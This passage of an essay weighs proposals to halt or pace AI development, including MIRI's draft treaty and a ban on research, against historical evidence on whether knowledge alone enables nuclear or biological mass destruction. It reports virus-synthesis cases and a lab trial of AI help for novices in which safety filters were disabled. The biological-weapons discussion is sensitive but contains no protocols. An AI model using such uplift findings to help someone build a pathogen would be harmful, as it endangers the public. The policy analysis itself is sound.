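Any country can ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council has to approve it unanimously. This is a weakness, because the United States and China can each veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their own spies as well, and promise whistleblowers protection and asylum. These measures may be enough to find a giant data centre, but they are less likely to find a few thousand chips inside a military base.

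Under the draft, members would first respond to violations with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, whether or not the offending country had signed. That member would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a country that had not signed. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most treaties bind only their signatories and that strikes on outsiders would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

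Scher and colleagues also worry that a country could seize its own monitored data centres and start a forbidden training run almost at once, because it would already have the chips. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the delay to perhaps a decade. They decided against this because it would end the use of existing AI, and because they were optimistic that monitoring would work.

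That optimism depends on stopping AI development early. In August 2025 they thought that running existing models could not do much to help build a superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models do a good deal more AI research now. If running a model can produce better training methods, inspectors have to watch what the model is working on, which is much more intrusive and difficult.

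### Why the plan also needs a ban on research

Scher and colleagues don't think chip controls alone would keep working. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and the draft assumes the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. To catch the same systems, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so in about four years inspectors would have to worry about home computers too.

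The draft therefore restricts knowledge as well, and it lists the forbidden research, which Joy never did. Countries would have to control or prohibit research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI, greatly reduce the computing power it needs, allow training to be spread across many small sites, or produce better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work.

The draft also faces Joy's difficulties, above all how to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Research on medical diagnosis or new materials is welcome unless it also advances general abilities, so a regulator would have to judge what a method might lead to, preferably before anyone had tried it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, a version of the same rule on the book's website, avoids some of these judgements by being broader. It restricts any improvement in the methods for making leading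 models, and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. This rule is easier to apply, but it would also restrict a great deal of harmless work.

The main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. Courts have not settled whether this "born secret" rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print how the hydrogen bomb works. Joy expected a conflict of this kind.

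To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track their jobs and put auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could manage that number, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few of these people, with ordinary computers, could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention. The research ban therefore faces the problem of knowledge-enabled mass destruction, even though scarce hardware was supposed to make such a ban unnecessary.

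Even a leaky ban on research would help. If it only cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, the 16-chip limit would take almost seven years to shrink to a single chip, instead of two and a half. Merkle's claim that relinquishment is useless unless it is perfect does not apply to a rule that only has to slow progress, except when a sudden breakthrough occurs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven in one step.

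### Pacing

Most of the proposals that gained support inside the AI industry in 2026 were milder. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A company that had made a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

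Amodei opposes a general pause. MIRI's draft would hold AI at roughly its present level, possibly for decades, until people know how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei's plan would let AI keep improving, with some checks before each step. His plan is much less burdensome and easier to agree to, because a company that obeys it loses a few months at most. But it relies on a waiting period of 60 to 90 days being long enough to find out whether a model is dangerous, and on the government acting if it is. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to make such systems safe, the waiting periods would only delay the disaster by a few months per model.

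A pacing law could also be a step towards a ban, since both require governments to know who is training what. MIRI's 2026 summary suggests a gradual route in which the United States and China would first track their own chips and promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against small first steps, on the grounds that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". The gradual route looks more realistic, because neither government is likely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres at the start.

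David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies want rules that keep competitors out. It has some merit, because a rich company can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new one can. But the waiting period would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own. The same charge would make no sense against MIRI's treaty, which would end the leading companies' main line of research.

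### Rivals, liberty and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept Vinge's warning in the case of a country that stops alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, a third country would probably catch up a couple of years later. This is why they want worldwide enforcement.

Whether China would agree to a treaty depends partly on how dangerous its government thinks AI is. Vinge and McGinnis assumed that whoever wins the race gains power. Yudkowsky and Soares think the winner dies with everyone else, in which case neither side would gain by cheating. The treaty is much easier to defend if both governments believe this. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent and suspected its rival of cheating might still prefer to race. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent risk should persuade anyone, but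 they concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop.

China might also find it hard to carry out an agreement it had signed. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that a similar plan, from the campaign group ControlAI, would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. MIRI's draft is open to the same criticism, because each country would have to set up its own agency to police research.

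Other critics are more afraid of the people who would enforce a halt. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the book's proposals as "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" that would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, worries instead that a pause would make it more likely that one superintelligence comes to dominate all the others, which he considers the greatest danger. He argued this in a debate with Yudkowsky that Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* summarises.

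Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for liberty, because one to ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence. That is a fair answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It won't persuade people who don't, because for them the treaty's main effect would be to let the US and Chinese governments decide who may own powerful computers.

Max More, one of Joy's original critics, had called relinquishment a utopian fantasy in 2000. In January 2026 he debated Yudkowsky online at an event held by the transhumanist organisation Humanity Plus. The other speakers were the futurists Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), More argued that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to freedom. He also said that everyone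 is already dying of ageing, so blocking an AI that might cure it would cause deaths. He had said much the same about nanotechnology and genetics in 2000.

His argument about authoritarianism is weaker against limits on chips than it was against Joy. Aguirre points out that a cap on computing power would place requirements on only a few large companies, and most people would never meet an inspector. The argument is much stronger against the research ban, under which governments would monitor the work of thousands of scientists and forbid them to publish some of it.

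Delay also does harm, and how much depends on where the limit is set. Aguirre would start with a cap of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. That would allow far more capable medical and scientific AI but leave much less margin for error. More rather undercut his own case by adding that language models were hitting their limits and had done nothing truly novel. If so, a ban on training bigger ones would not delay a cure for ageing by much. But his forecast was poor, as AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades.

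When Vita-More asked how he would deal with countries that broke an agreement, Yudkowsky imagined that the United States and China had banned AI and North Korea had broken the ban. In his scenario, the United States and China would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons because they would fear AI more than nuclear war. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who openly sides with More, reports that Yudkowsky would count the bombing as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

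Sandberg thought the scenario more plausible than it sounds, because treaties and their dull technical documents do shape how states behave. He was more troubled that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, and so harder to monitor. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, still require enormous enrichment plants, he said.

Yudkowsky told the panel that they disagreed about facts and predictions, not values. That is true of most of the argument, but probably not all of it. In 2000 More valued progress above mere survival, and evidence about chips or inspectors could not settle whether he was right.

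## Is knowledge enough to cause mass destruction?

Joy, Kurzweil and the early AI writers mostly argued about what to do once individuals could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Other critics doubted that this would ever happen, or that anyone in 2000 could know whether it would.

### Two critics who doubted the forecast

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (April 2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, compared Joy to the futurists of the 1950s who had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Enthusiasts looked forward to the end of electricity monopolies, and pessimists expected an apocalypse. Both groups considered only the technology and overlooked the protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours of damaged reactors, which together slowed nuclear power "to a crawl".

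Brown and Duguid called this mistake "tunnel vision". They argued that society shapes a technology while it develops, and that this was already happening to genetic engineering. It had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, but since then Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers had begun boycotting engineered food. Brown and Duguid knew nanotechnology first-hand, because Drexler and Merkle had worked with them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Drexler and Merkle had run computer simulations of molecular machines, but nobody had laid out a detailed route from there to practical ones. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating the remaining steps as trivial once someone has taken the first.

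They were right about nanotechnology and half right about engineered crops, which most of Europe still refuses to grow but farmers elsewhere now plant on far more land than in 2000. Their forecast for AI was poor. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense and language. AI programs now learn from examples and hold fluent conversations.

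A bigger weakness in Brown and Duguid's argument is that the social forces they describe act through customers, voters and regulators. A company that builds reactors needs a licence and someone to buy the electricity, but Joy's vengeful biologist needs neither. Their argument therefore answers Joy's fear of careless companies much better than his fear of malicious individuals. Their example of the public holding back nuclear power also counts against Vinge and More, who thought that nobody could hold back a useful technology.

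Brown and Duguid ended by thanking Joy for his warning. They wrote that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent what they predicted by warning of it. (This is doubtful for Malthus, since better harvests owed little to his essay.) In a later version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid accepted that self-replication posed a profound challenge, but thought tunnel vision led people to overestimate the threats and underestimate the solutions.

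Michael Dertouzos of MIT objected that nobody can judge a technology in advance. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reproduces the main points of his column. He said that people still can't agree whether cars have been good or bad for society, even with hindsight, yet Joy wanted them to judge inventions that didn't exist. He added that faster chips won't necessarily become smarter, let alone copy themselves. He proposed waiting to find out "whether the potential dangers are supported by more than our imagination".

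In his exchange with Kurzweil, Dertouzos said there was no basis for asserting that machine intelligence would or would not be achieved. He also thought exponential progress in machines did not extend to the people who use them. He wrote that word processors had not produced better writings than those of Socrates, Descartes or Lao Tzu. Kurzweil replied that one can see the danger in every college biotechnology laboratory being able to make pathogens without foreseeing every use of the technology. A machine also doesn't have to be intelligent to be dangerous, since computer viruses copy themselves without any intelligence.

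Kurzweil has the stronger argument here. It is hard to judge whether cars have been good on balance, because that means adding up a century of effects, but whether a pathogen could kill millions is a much narrower question. If the danger is a contagious disease, the first conclusive evidence might be an epidemic. Joy's essay had already warned that a society that put off the right decision might find it too late to make it.

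Still, Dertouzos had a point, because anyone can imagine a disaster for any technology, and a society that acted on every such fear would have to give up a great deal. We need evidence short of an actual disaster. Some of it comes from people who tried to make weapons and some from experiments, the oldest of which concerned the atomic bomb.

### Designing a bomb from public sources

In the spring of 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design an atomic bomb without using secret information. The aim of this "Nth Country Experiment", as quoted in Nautilus, was to see whether "a few capable physicists", unfamiliar with nuclear weapons, "could produce a credible weapon design". The name came from intelligence analysts, who had worried about which country would be the fourth to get the bomb and, after France tested one in 1960,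 about an unspecified "Nth" country.

The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, which government reviewers have heavily censored. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published literature and unclassified computing help. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, so that no member's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track.

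The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took three because the physicists worked on it part-time. The total effort was about three person-years. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. Dobson and Selden then briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in the style of a television news programme. They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

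The quality of the design is in some doubt. According to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers reported that Livermore's own calculations, made with better computer codes, disagreed with the team's. Censors removed so much of this critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was. Frank also said that not just any three physicists could have produced the design, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

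According to a cost estimate also in the records, plutonium would be the major expense of a small country's weapon programme. A reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, at 1960s prices, and $10 million a year to run. They would need a staff of several hundred, whereas the design had taken three people.

Joy thought that scarce materials and secret information had together kept nuclear weapons in the hands of states. The experiment suggests that by 1967 secrecy already did little to stop others from designing a bomb, at least a basic one. The fact that no private group has built one since then therefore supports Joy's emphasis on materials.

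### Skills that nobody has written down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that bomb-making also depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice or from each other. Physics Today quotes their definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". For example, a designer's sense of which blueprints will work is tacit, so a spy cannot copy it along with the blueprints.

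They summarised their case in an article for The Independent. The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

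MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that people could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If designers retired without training successors, their skills would die with them, and a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the documents in front of it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

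Later bomb programmes seem to support the argument that building a bomb takes skill as well as information. The Soviet Union had a spy at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, but didn't test a bomb until 1949. Britain had sent scientists there, and still needed more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947. But both countries also had to build reactors and wait for plutonium, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from a lack of skill.

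In the Nth Country Experiment, three newcomers with a library designed an atomic bomb on paper, a task for which Los Alamos had needed famous physicists. The experiment does not show that published knowledge is enough to build one, because the three never had to cast, machine or assemble anything. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime physicists did not, and they had twenty years of published research to draw on. Their doctorates in physics had also given them judgement that is partly tacit.

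The two findings are fairly consistent. By the 1960s, most of what can be written down about bomb design was public, but the skill of turning a design into a working weapon was not. Frank said something similar when he introduced the team's briefings. He recalled that after the war people had believed in a secret that a spy could deliver "on a few pieces of paper", but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on.

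Building a nuclear bomb takes much more than knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs: fissile material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, a test site, and institutions able to run a huge construction project. When Selden was asked about terrorists decades later, he thought a group could build a bomb if its members were "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

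### Why Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed

Biological weapons are a better test of Joy's premise because they need no fissile material. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the best-known private attempt to produce them. Its leader predicted an apocalypse and wanted to hasten it. The cult had thousands of members and, by some estimates, as much as a billion dollars in assets. A man who had done graduate research in virology at Kyoto University led its biological work.

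Between 1990 and 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building for several days. Neighbours complained about the smell, and scientists later found that the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult's chemical weapons were more effective. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, though its plant for producing the gas in bulk never worked properly.

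Aum had money, premises, time and people with science degrees, so its failure is good evidence that these were not enough to cause mass destruction in the early 1990s. But Aum is only one group, and an eccentric one whose leader valued devotion above competence. A better-run organisation might have noticed its mistakes.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University thinks the problem is general. She has studied government weapons programmes and found that even they had trouble passing on skills. One Soviet plant took five years to produce an anthrax weapon, despite having another institute's full instructions and samples. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that analysts think too narrowly about tacit knowledge. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to teams and tends to disappear when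 the members separate. Some is in the way an organisation arranges its work, so no single person can have all of it.

She adds that turning a germ into a weapon also requires producing it in quantity, keeping it stable, testing it and spreading it, and that each stage needs different skills. Secrecy makes the work harder, because people who are hiding from the police can't easily consult experts or learn from one another. Even the threat of a search has made programmes stop work, move equipment and destroy stocks, and she counts Aum among the examples. If she is right, people working in secret would be less capable than Kurzweil feared.

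Her argument is strongest for weapons like anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, so an attacker needs a lot of it. Joy was more afraid of a disease that would multiply by itself. An attacker would still need skill to use such a disease, but armies' experience of trying to produce weapons by the ton is a less reliable guide in that case.

### Scientists who made viruses from published sequences

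Since 2002, scientists have repeatedly built viruses from their published genetic sequences, without starting from a natural sample. The work has become faster even as the viruses have become larger:

| Announced | Virus | Who made it | Reported time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Polio, about 7,500 genetic letters | A virology group at Stony Brook University, New York | About three years; $300,000 from the US Defense Department |
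| 2003 | A virus that infects only bacteria, about 5,400 letters | Craig Venter's institute in Maryland | About two weeks |
| 2017 | Horsepox, about 212,000 letters | A poxvirus laboratory at the University of Alberta | About six months; roughly $100,000 |
| 2020 | The virus that causes COVID-19, about 30,000 letters | A coronavirus team in Bern, Switzerland | About a week once the synthetic DNA had arrived |

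The horsepox genome was about 28 times as long as polio's, but the project took a sixth of the time and a third of the money that the polio project had. Horsepox is not known to harm people, but it is related to smallpox, and the announcement alarmed many biosecurity specialists. The World Health Organization's smallpox advisory committee noted in a report that the work had not required exceptional skill, money or time.

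David Evans, who led the horsepox project, had studied poxviruses for decades, and work that counts as unexceptional in a laboratory like his might be too difficult for almost anyone outside it. Kathleen Vogel, a social scientist who studied the polio project, found that one stage depended on craft skills that even experienced laboratories had trouble reproducing. The cases show that a small team of specialists can turn a published sequence into a living virus for the price of a house deposit, but not that an amateur can do so.

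Aum's failure is no longer reassuring. In 1993, a group that wanted a dangerous pathogen had to get hold of a sample. Now a sequence in a public database can be enough for people with the right skills, which is why Kurzweil and Joy objected to publishing the genome of the 1918 flu.

AI has since begun to write sequences too. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, told 80,000 Hours about AI-designed genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. Some worked in the laboratory, and better than the natural viruses, but people with laboratory training had to make and test them. University of Cambridge researchers likewise call the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

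### Can AI replace practice?

SecureBio, an American pandemic-prevention organisation, disputes how much attackers' inexperience protects the public. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak separate basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with a teacher, or weeks without one. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They agree that this judgement is a real barrier, but argue that an attacker may not always need it. About 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a contest to engineer living things.

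The students have teachers and working laboratories, so they aren't quite the lone beginners of Joy's argument. A better test would put beginners in a laboratory with no teacher and compare what they could do with and without AI.

Active Site, a Massachusetts non-profit, ran that test in the summer of 2025. There was good reason to expect AI to help. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Scale Labs describes a separate study in which beginners with AI beat trained experts on several written and computer-based tests. Earlier public trials in a real laboratory had involved ten people or fewer.

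For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks stood in for making a virus from its sequence, but used a harmless virus. The staff gave safety training and no other help, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

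The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks:

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| What specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted for the three tasks | 27% | 12% |

On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. At the low end of that range, AI would have made success less likely.

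Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The results partly support both sides of the argument about skill. More than half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow human cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a teacher, so Jia and colleagues are probably right about basic skills. But around 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the three central tasks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly say that even these tasks were easier than the real work, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project.

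The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial also tested beginners, whereas a person with some training might ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

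### Bad advice or clumsy hands

SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found a cause for the beginners' failure other than the lack of practice that the trial had first suggested. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at a task that involved assembling DNA, the only task in which the AI group finished behind the other group on a tracked step.

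Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) finished the task, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong one. In the new count, only 29 of the 60 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The AI models had often given participants bad advice.

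If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may have been more able to begin with. 17 of them failed despite choosing correctly, so practice still mattered.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This weakens one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's arguments, that beginners can't recognise errors in AI advice, because the errors are becoming rarer. Her other argument, that even perfect instructions don't give people skill, is unaffected. The trial tested mid-2025 software, so it probably understates how much current models can help a beginner. The size of the difference will be unclear until someone repeats the trial.

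Professional scientists have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### What has become cheap and what has not

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) restates Joy's worry more carefully. He asks whether anyone will discover "recipes for ruin", by which he means simple, inexpensive instructions that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen says nobody knows of such a recipe today. He expects people to find one eventually, and thinks that AI much more capable than humans would make that happen sooner.

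His definition is more useful than Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" because it makes clear that everything has to be cheap at once. Neither nuclear nor biological weapons meet that standard at present:

| | Nuclear weapon | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Basic design largely public since the 1960s | Many genomes and papers are public, and AI can explain them |
| Materials | Still scarce and guarded | Synthetic DNA costs far less than in 2002 |
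| Equipment | Reactors or enrichment plants | A well-equipped laboratory, of which there are many |
| Skill | Teams of specialists | Basic skills take weeks to learn; expert judgement takes years |

Materials and equipment remain the main obstacles to building nuclear weapons. For pathogens, the main obstacle is now skill, which is less reliable because governments can't guard a skill that universities teach to thousands of people every year the way they guard plutonium. Joy was right that scarce materials would stop being the main obstacle for some weapons, but wrong that knowledge would be enough. For now, the people who could misuse biology are mostly trained specialists with access to a laboratory, whom governments can license and employers can supervise. Joy feared a much larger group, and better AI could enlarge the current one.

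Some scientists also want to restrict access to part of the instructions. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed limits on certain data about infectious diseases, because AI models trained on the data might help design deadly viruses. The researchers would treat this data like sensitive health records. These limits, like Kurzweil and Joy's request about the 1918 flu, cannot protect data already online.

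Nielsen admits that his forecast rests on intuition. He points out that the atomic bomb would have seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the physics. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who knew explosives well, insisted it would never go off. His mistake is a good reason to distrust any feeling that we already know all the great dangers. But the bomb needs fissile material, so it isn't an example of a cheap weapon, and Nielsen has no example of a discovery that met his whole definition.

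He also explains why the evidence that Dertouzos wanted is hard to supply. The most convincing way to show that a recipe exists would be to publish it, which no responsible person would do. And a warning that persuades people might lead them to prevent the disaster, as Brown and Duguid said of earlier prophets, so the warning would never be confirmed. The Active Site trial partly avoids this difficulty by giving beginners harmless tasks that need similar skills, so researchers can measure how close ordinary people are to a dangerous ability without giving it to them.

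## Do bans stop research or drive it underground?

Governments can license trained biologists and inspect their laboratories, so they have some chance of stopping a dangerous kind of biological research. Kurzweil objected that responsible scientists would obey a ban while less responsible people carried on in secret. He gave no example, but his claim can be checked against attempts by governments and scientists to give up biological weapons, some early genetic engineering, human cloning, embryo editing and, most recently, a kind of artificial bacterium.

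### Putting numbers on the argument

Kurzweil's warning makes three claims: some people will break the ban, they will finish what they start, and the result will be more dangerous than open work would have been. To test it, let q be the probability that a ban holds. Let R be the risk of disaster if everyone works in the open, and S the risk if the ban fails and someone works in secret. Leaving aside the benefits people lose, the ban is safer when:

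(1 − q) × S < R

In other words, q has to be greater than 1 − R/S.

In 2001 Yudkowsky used a numerical example to illustrate how badly people reason about extreme risks, not to estimate the effects of a ban on AI. He imagined people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable. Faced with a definite 20 per cent risk, they might prefer a plan with an "alleged" 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk. That plan's total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, which is more than four times the risk they were trying to avoid.

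| | Open risk (R) | Secret risk (S) | Ban's risk if q is 5% | Ban is safer if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's figures | 20% | 90% | 85.5% | 78% |
| Open work is nearly as dangerous as secret work | 80% | 90% | 85.5% | 11% |
| As in the first row, but only one secret project in five succeeds | 20% | 18% | 17.1% | 0% |

Whether a ban is worth trying depends heavily on how dangerous open development is. On Yudkowsky's figures, even a ban that will probably work is not good enough. If open development has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster, a ban with one chance in eight of holding is worth trying. The risk from secret work can't exceed 100 per cent, so anyone who puts the risk from open development at 80 per cent has to accept that a ban needs at most a 20 per cent chance of holding to break even. Someone who puts the risk from open development at 5 per cent can believe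 that secret work is many times more dangerous, and can reasonably ask for a ban that is almost certain to hold.

This may help to explain why Yudkowsky changed sides. By 2023 he expected disaster whoever built a superintelligence, so R and S were both close to 100 per cent and a ban was worth trying even if it had only a small chance of holding. He could therefore support one without becoming more confident that it would work.

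The last row of the table tests an assumption about S, the chance that the cheats succeed multiplied by the danger if they do. If secret work is 90 per cent likely to be disastrous once finished, but only one secret project in five finishes, S is 18 per cent. The ban is then safer however much cheating there is, contrary to Merkle's claim that a ban has to be perfect.

The formula's most serious omission is delay, since a ban that eventually fails can still postpone the technology. A ban with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years and an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. On average, it would give people twenty more years to live and to work on safety. Yudkowsky considered delay in 2001, writing that relinquishment makes sense only if postponing the technology by a few years is worth letting a "noncompliant state or faction" develop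 it first. He thought a few years were worth very little, but someone who expected researchers to use them well could disagree.

Governments can also repeal a ban even if no one has cheated. The work then resumes in the open and the risk returns to R, possibly reduced by what people learned during the ban.

### The treaty that Joy admired

Joy thought relinquishment had already worked once. He called the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to give up biological weapons "a shining example of relinquishment". President Nixon announced it in November 1969. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the weapons programme had just reached fruition after 25 years. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years, keeping only defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention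 of 1972 banned every country that joined from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), it had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, and between 1969 and 1971 its leaders had decided on a new and much larger programme. The programme would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war than natural ones. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Soviet programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories at its peak, though other estimates are higher.

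Zilinskas writes that the Soviet biological weapons programme was classified more highly than even the nuclear one, because nuclear weapons were legal. Some of the staff did not know that they were breaking a treaty. Vladimir Pasechnik ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, and his team produced a form of plague that could survive in the air as a spray. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he told interviewers that for a long time he had not known the work broke a treaty.

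Outsiders had a strong hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. The full extent of the programme emerged only after Pasechnik defected in 1989 and Kanatjan Alibekov, another senior manager, followed him. Chas (2022) reports that the two men revealed that the Soviet military had mass-produced smallpox as a weapon. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention, but Russian officials have since denied it again.

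All this was public knowledge by 2000, and Alibekov had published a memoir the year before. Yet Joy did not mention the Soviet programme when he cited the convention as a reason for hope. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main parties, had cheated on a huge scale for about twenty years. Because the convention had no inspectors, it took an accident and two defectors to expose the programme.

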